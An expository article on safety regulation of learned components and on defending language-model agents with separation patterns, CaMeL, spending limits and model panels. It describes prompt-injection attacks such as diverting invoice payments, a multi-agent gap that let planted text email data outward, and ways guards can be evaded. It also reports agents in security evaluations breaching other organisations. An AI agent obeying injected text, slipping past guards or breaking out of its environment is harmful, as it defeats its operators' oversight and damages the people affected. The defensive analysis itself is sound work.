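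A careful development process can still produce a bad network, and tests of the finished network can't establish very low failure rates, so regulators need evidence from both the process and the tests.

### A learned valve controller behind a trip

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the standard behind safety integrity levels (SILs), lists AI only as a way to correct faults in running software, and recommends against using it at SIL 2 or above. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a working group at Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology concludes that AI techniques differ so much from those in conventional safety standards that developers will need alternative safety arguments. The group found no generally agreed norms for good practice.

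ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, offers a way to sort the cases. It first classifies a learned component by how it is used:

| Usage level | Role | Example in a water tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A camera network replaces the float switch that trips the inlet |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A network looks for wear in the float switch and alerts an engineer |
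| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, with or without automated decisions | A model helps engineers write the trip's software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller makes the trip act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and prevented from affecting it | The same controller, with separation and limits on what it can do |

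The report then sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify additional properties and methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. Class III is technology for which engineers can't identify such properties and methods.

Suppose the tank's owner replaces the ordinary level controller with a small neural network that reads the level and flow and sets the inlet valve. The float switch still trips the inlet at 3.5 metres. The network belongs at level C because it can let the water rise to 3.5 metres more often than the old controller did. It isn't part of the trip, which rules out level A, and it isn't a development tool, which rules out level B.

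The technology is probably Class II. Existing standards don't explain how to review a network's weights, but for a network with only a few inputs, engineers might be able to prove that it always reduces the valve opening when the level is high. A large network that works directly from camera images could easily be Class III.

Level C has practical consequences even though the trip hasn't changed. Suppose the tank has a SIL 2 trip that fails with probability 0.0016, and the owner can tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years.

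| Controller | Demands on the trip | Overflow with the existing trip | Failure probability the trip may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | One in 10 years | One in 6,250 years | 0.002 (SIL 2) |
| Learned | One in 2 years | One in 1,250 years | 0.0004 (SIL 3) |

A learned controller that saves energy but makes the trip act five times as often would therefore need a SIL 3 trip. If demands came more than about once a year, the SIL limits on dangerous failures per hour would apply instead.

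The owner could instead try to move the network to level D. A conventional program with its own level sensor could act as a limiter, closing the valve at 3.2 metres whatever the network commanded. The network also must not be able to reach the trip's settings over the plant's computer network, as the Triton attackers did. If the separation and the limiter are good enough, the report sets no specific functional-safety requirements for the network, and the owner can retrain it without assuring it again as a safety component. The owner must assure the limiter instead, but it is much simpler than the network.

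TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes options and does not set requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to set them but was still in draft in 2025.

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published similar, non-binding principles for using AI in operational technology. They advise against letting AI such as language models make safety decisions, and call for human oversight and ways to fail safely. This would allow the learned valve controller but not a learned trip, at least if the trip used a language model.

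### Road vehicles rely on the developer's argument

Carmakers can't keep learned components out of critical roles as easily, because an automated car needs to recognise pedestrians. Their standards therefore put more weight on evidence about the model.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends two existing standards to AI. One covers faults, such as a broken sensor. The other covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, as with Uber's software in Tempe. Developers following ISO/PAS 8800 derive safety requirements for the model, manage its data accordingly, and build an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

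UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, covers the whole autonomous vehicle. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and it gives long lists of topics the developer has to consider. It doesn't prescribe a technology or set a maximum failure rate for a pedestrian detector.

This flexibility lets developers use methods that a more detailed standard might rule out or not cover. It also leaves the developer and the assessor to decide how good the perception has to be, which is the hardest judgement. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

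### European law

EU law contains the clearest binding rules on learned safety components. Under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, an independent body approved by a national authority must assess any safety component that has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning and performs a safety function. The manufacturer can't certify the component itself. The same applies to such a system built into a machine. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that its maker freezes before sale.

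The regulation also requires a self-evolving control system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. This limit resembles the virtual cages that engineers build around robots, and it is easier to check than how well the system has learned.

The AI Act covers more products and uses. Its high-risk category includes safety components of many regulated products and of critical infrastructure such as water and gas supplies. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

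The Act's original definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people or property, even if they don't perform a safety function. A learned valve controller in a public water supply could therefore fall under the Act, although TR 5469 places it outside the safety function. Whether it does might depend on if a conventional trip removes the danger.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. Those for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, according to a Commission proposal on the Council of the EU's register, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has since postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. For aircraft, the Act applies indirectly, through the aviation rules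 that EASA is now drafting.

### Learning after approval

A component that keeps learning in service may come to differ from the one regulators assessed. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which developers freeze before installing them, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. It will start with learned systems, and EASA's current guidance likewise assumes that training happens offline. Developers can still retrain a model on the ground, but they then have to assess how the new version affects their evidence.

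The AI Act is more permissive. A high-risk system may continue to learn without a new assessment if its provider defined the changes in advance and included them in the original assessment. A provider could do this for a controller that adjusts one setting within a fixed range, but would find it much harder to describe in advance how retraining might change millions of weights.

Even a frozen model can become unsafe when its surroundings change. Article 72 of the Act requires providers to check that high-risk systems still comply after they enter use. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes measuring how far a robot's behaviour and operating conditions have drifted from those for which it was certified. If the robot's behaviour has changed, its operator restricts what it may do. If only the warehouse around it has changed, the original certificate no longer covers its conditions, and someone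 has to recertify the robot or revise its operating domain.

The distinction is helpful, but the distance is hard to measure. Eide and Holt admit that no single number captures it, so operators would have to rely on indirect signs, such as changes in sensor data. They report no trial of the method in their preprint.

### Three ways to decide

The documents combine three approaches: restricting the function, requiring a conventional guard, and accepting evidence about the model.

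| Document | Status | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Restrict the function, then require evidence |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications | Require evidence |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft in June 2026 | Restrict the function, then require evidence |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy | Restrict the function |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published, no requirements | Depends on usage and technology |
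| CISA and partners' principles | Advice | Restrict the function |
| ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | Published, voluntary | Require evidence |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding, applies from January 2027 | Require independent assessment and limit behaviour |
| AI Act | Binding, high-risk duties postponed | Require evidence and human oversight |

Restricting the function is the easiest approach to enforce, because a regulator can refuse a level A network without understanding it. But the approach depends on a correct hazard analysis. Boeing classified unwanted activation of MCAS as less severe than it was, and a developer could make the same mistake with a learned component. Restrictions that keep a person in charge also assume that the person can spot a bad recommendation in time. EASA (2026) warns that placing someone "in the loop" is not enough.

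A rule that requires a conventional guard allows much more capable models and can still apply after a model is retrained. US securities rules already work this way. Brokers must block orders over their limits, whatever program produced them. Similarly, EASA may exempt software tools used by aviation organisations from qualification if someone independently verifies all their output. The approach works best where a simple instrument can measure the hazard, such as the water level in a tank. The valve example shows that a regulator can't ignore the controller after approving the guard, because a worse controller may need a better guard.

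Evidence about the model is the least developed of the three, but it is the only one that could eventually justify a learned component where no simple guard exists and the function is too useful to forbid. Aviation regulators have so far declined to accept it at the two highest levels, while the road standards let a developer make the case for a learned pedestrian detector whose failure could kill someone. Aviation can wait because its conventional controls already work well, but there is no conventional pedestrian detector to use instead.

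## Can the same separation be applied to language-model agents?

A learned pedestrian detector can misjudge what is on the road, but its output cannot change the car's destination. Language-model agents lack this protection. They are programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that read files, send emails or make payments. The same model reads the documents, decides what to do and issues the tool calls, so there is no boundary between sensing and control logic. Engineers can rebuild much of that boundary around the model, and this works best for routine tasks with a few well-defined actions.

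### When data becomes an instruction

Suppose a company's agent reads incoming invoices and pays them. One invoice contains small print with an instruction to send the money to a different account. The model receives the company's instructions and the invoice as one stream of text, and it may follow the small print as if the company had written it. Security engineers call this prompt injection. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

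The water tank's level sensor can also send a false value, but its interface carries only a single number, which cannot override the controller's set point. A language-model agent takes in text, where instructions look the same as data.

One response is to make the model more resistant by training it to ignore instructions in documents, marking untrusted text, or having a second model screen inputs. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 test attacks against agents built on each of five models. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. That is a large improvement, but the attacks were fixed in advance, and they note that in large-scale tests, attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model evaluated.

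### Deciding before reading

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. This is stricter than making the agent resistant to prompt injection, which they don't expect to give reliable guarantees on its own. They describe six designs that apply the principle to different degrees.

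| Pattern | How it works | What it leaves open or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Tasks that depend on the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Injected text can change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can get itself misclassified |
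| Dual model | One model has tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads it but has no tools | The second model can return false values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted data arrives | Injected text can still change values in the program |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Instructions hidden in the data that the system retrieves |

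Map-reduce shows how much a narrow interface helps. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among a company's files and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads everything, instructions in a malicious file could make it send other documents to an attacker. In map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and can only output "invoice" or "not an invoice". The worst a malicious file can do is pass as an invoice, which the attacker could also have achieved by sending a fake one.

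All six patterns work by preventing the agent from doing some things a user might want. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider these limits worthwhile because they doubt anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current language models.

### CaMeL: a program with labelled data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the dual-model and code-then-execute patterns. Suppose a user asks it to pay the bill in a certain file:

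1. A privileged model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but not the bill. It writes a short program that reads the file, extracts the account number and the amount, and makes the payment.
2. A conventional interpreter runs the program. When it needs something from the bill, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return values.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything the program computes from a value inherits its labels.
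4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy and blocks the call if they break it.

The quarantined model does the sensing, the program is the control logic, and the interpreter acts as a guard in front of the tools. An instruction hidden in the bill can't add a second payment, because the program was complete before any model read the bill. But the instruction can make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number, so the policy has to block payment to that account.

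*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. This would stop a diverted payment, but it would also stop an honest one, because the amount owed comes from the bill, which is itself untrusted. A company could accept the amount from the bill and take the account number from its own records, but it would then need another check to catch a wrong amount.

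### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Most published results use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's results there as stopping nearly all attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. Other researchers have since confirmed the security but often found a larger drop in completed tasks.

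*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The figure of 29 may be too low, because the researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison and had an interest in the outcome. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes. This is consistent with the example of the bill, where a strict rule blocks the payment the user asked for.

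Separation lowers task completion less with stronger models. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. The privileged model has to write code that handles a file it hasn't seen, and stronger models probably do this better. Even for the strongest models, the researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool.

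Planning everything in advance also suits AgentDojo unusually well. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan along the way. They built a benchmark of 60 longer tasks that all require this. Some of the instructions the agent finds in these tasks are helpful, such as a checkout page that asks it to log in first. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness on this benchmark, and most other defences either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. The separation therefore works best on tasks where someone could write down the steps beforehand, and a company might manage those tasks with ordinary software.

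### Gaps at the boundaries

Labels protect data only if the interpreter tracks them correctly. CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a program changes it in response to a secret, but Garby and colleagues found that leaving a variable unchanged can also reveal a secret. For example, if a program changes a variable only when a bank balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high but carries no label. Garby and colleagues built an alternative system with machine-checked proofs about how information flows through it. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off.

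A larger gap opens when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill et al. set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL: one to coordinate the work, one to read a database and one to send messages. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applications, and planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to the outsider. The system as a whole therefore failed to keep untrusted data out of its plan, even though each agent had done so individually.

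The remedy is a separate channel for data between agents, so that the receiving agent's planning model never sees it. The interpreter enforces this by rejecting any request that mixes tool results into the instructions. On the benchmark with 949 attacks per model, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and to zero when the separate channel was added. Without the separate channel, an attacker who knew about the gap between agents would presumably succeed more than 0.2% of the time, because the benchmark's attacks were not designed to exploit it.

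### Limits on what the agent can pay

Some guards check the action itself, as a broker's pre-trade limits do, regardless of where the data came from. They enforce the agent's permissions in software the model can't change. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests such a design by inserting a malicious tool call directly, as if an attacker had already fooled the model, and checking whether the surrounding system stops it. This is the right test for a guard because the result doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists attack.

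Suppose the company lets its agent pay only suppliers on an approved list, up to $10,000 per payment and $50,000 per day. The list contains each supplier's account number, and only the finance department can change it. On a day with no other payments, the guard would respond as follows:

| What the agent tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Pay $4,600 into an attacker's account | The payee list blocks it |
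| Pay an approved supplier $80,000 | The payment cap blocks it |
| Pay an approved supplier $9,000 ten times | Five payments go through, then the daily cap blocks the rest |
| Pay $6,400 on an invoice for $4,600 | The payment goes through |
| Pay the same $4,600 invoice twice | Both payments go through |
| Pay $4,600 for goods that never arrived | The payment goes through |

The guard's three simple rules limit the loss to $50,000 a day, or $250,000 if the company checks its accounts only once every five working days. They also allow payments only to known suppliers, so the company can probably get most of the money back, and an outsider gains little by attacking the agent.

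They don't distinguish the agent's mistakes from its correct payments, because a plausible wrong payment to an approved supplier looks just like a right one. To catch these mistakes, the guard needs another source of information. It could compare each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and allow only one payment per order. That would catch all three wrong payments at the bottom of the table, as long as the agent can't edit those records. It would help less with a lawyer's bill, which may have no agreed price or delivery to check against.

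Other permissions have the same weakness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can make it send confidential data in a plausible message. Limiting the number of emails would hardly help, since one may be enough to leak the data.

### A panel of models as the guard

For some actions, no simple rule separates safe from unsafe. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that fixes a database connection by opening the database to the whole internet. The agent has permission to change firewall rules and the command is valid, but a person who knew what the agent was trying to fix would reject it.

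They propose that several language models certify such changes. The agent submits the proposed change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a record of what it observed. Two, four or seven models review the submission, depending on the risk. The models come from different families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. They can read the relevant data but can't change anything. Each model votes, and the system weights the votes by past reliability. Certain specialists can veto a change. A conventional gate then checks the signatures on the votes before it carries out the change.

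He and Yu tested this on 500 synthetic scenarios, of which they used 100 for tuning. The results on the clearly safe or unsafe scenarios among the other 400 were:

| Who checks the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent that proposed it | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel built on one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| The mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

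The single-model panel did slightly worse than one agent reviewing its own work. That panel used a small, fast model, so its result alone doesn't show that a lack of diversity was the cause. Removing the diversity requirement from the full system is a fairer test, and it raised the share of unsafe approvals from 0.3% to 6.9%.

Language models share many errors, so He and Yu also simulated panels whose members tend to fail together. With fully correlated errors, the mixed panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes. These results can't support a SIL claim, because He and Yu generated the scenarios from templates and labelled them themselves. If the scenarios were a fair sample of real demands, a failure probability of 0.3% would fall in the SIL 2 range and 8.4% in the SIL 1 range.

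The method also depends on calibration, which means that a model's confidence scores match how often it is right. He and Yu adjust a model's stated confidence using its record on earlier cases. They admit that this adjustment can go out of date when a supplier updates a model or the company changes a prompt, even if the certification system stays the same. Someone therefore has to keep checking past decisions against what happened. The system measures how often pairs of models fail together, which can miss failures that three or more share.

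If the gate works, He and Yu can prove that no change happens without a valid certificate, but this does not guarantee safety, because a bad change can still receive a valid certificate. The reviewing models also read text from the agent and from system logs, so an attacker can try to inject instructions into that text. If an agent may keep revising a rejected proposal, each attempt is another chance of a wrong approval, as Wan and colleagues showed for guards that test one action at a time.

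### Work without a clear definition of harm

A guard protects only against hazards that someone has specified. A company can list many of the hazards of a payment. But when an agent is asked to "tidy up the project files", deleting a folder might be exactly what the task requires or a serious mistake, and which it is may depend on something a colleague said last week.

For general-purpose AI, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore put more weight on resilience, which means accepting that some failures will happen and preparing to recover from them. An agent could move files to an archive for 30 days instead of deleting them, or save emails as drafts until someone has looked at them. Such measures are often easier than defining harm precisely. However, Bloomfield and Rushby say that resilience isn't directly applicable where a failure would be irreversible or have severe consequences for society.

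Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that when people must approve every sensitive action, those who are tired or overloaded will approve unsafe ones. The Citigroup trader who dismissed 711 warnings with one click is an extreme example.

### Refusal halfway through a task

Refusing to act is often a safe state for software before a task starts, but it may not be halfway through. Suppose an agent is replacing the password that several programs use to reach a database. If a guard stops it after it has changed the password but before it has updated all the programs, some of them lose access. Refusing can also cause harm in the invoice example, where fake invoices could use up the daily cap by noon and leave the electricity bill unpaid.

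Nikolaou and colleagues reduce this problem with CaMeLoT, which checks CaMeL's program before it runs. In their example, an agent may disconnect a computer from the network only with approval from the incident response team. CaMeL would check for approval when the program tried to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long analysis and several other changes. CaMeLoT follows every path through the program beforehand. If a path lacks the approval, CaMeLoT describes it to the planning model, which can add the missing step. The method simplifies loops, so it will sometimes reject a safe program.

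Checking the whole plan also allows rules about what an agent must do. A security team might require its agent to resolve every incident or pass it to a person before finishing. A guard that can only block actions can't enforce this, because an agent that does nothing never triggers it. CaMeLoT can reject a plan in which some path ends with the incident still open, though it can't ensure that the final step succeeds when the agent runs it.

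Some emergencies also require action that the guard would block. He and Yu say that operators need a way to override the panel when the models are unavailable or there is no time to wait. They want strict authentication, logging and a later review for every override, because the override mechanism gives an attacker another route to the same controls.

### Isolation

Payee lists, labels and panels work only if the agent cannot act except through the guard. This no-bypass condition is fairly easy to check for an agent whose only tool is a payment form, but much harder for one that can write and run its own programs on a networked computer, because any of those programs could give it a way around the guard. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, as the evaluation organisation METR described in *Brief independent investigation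 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency (2026). A company that wants to rely on spending limits should therefore keep the bank credentials in the guard and off any machine the agent can use, so that an agent that escapes its intended environment still can't make a payment.
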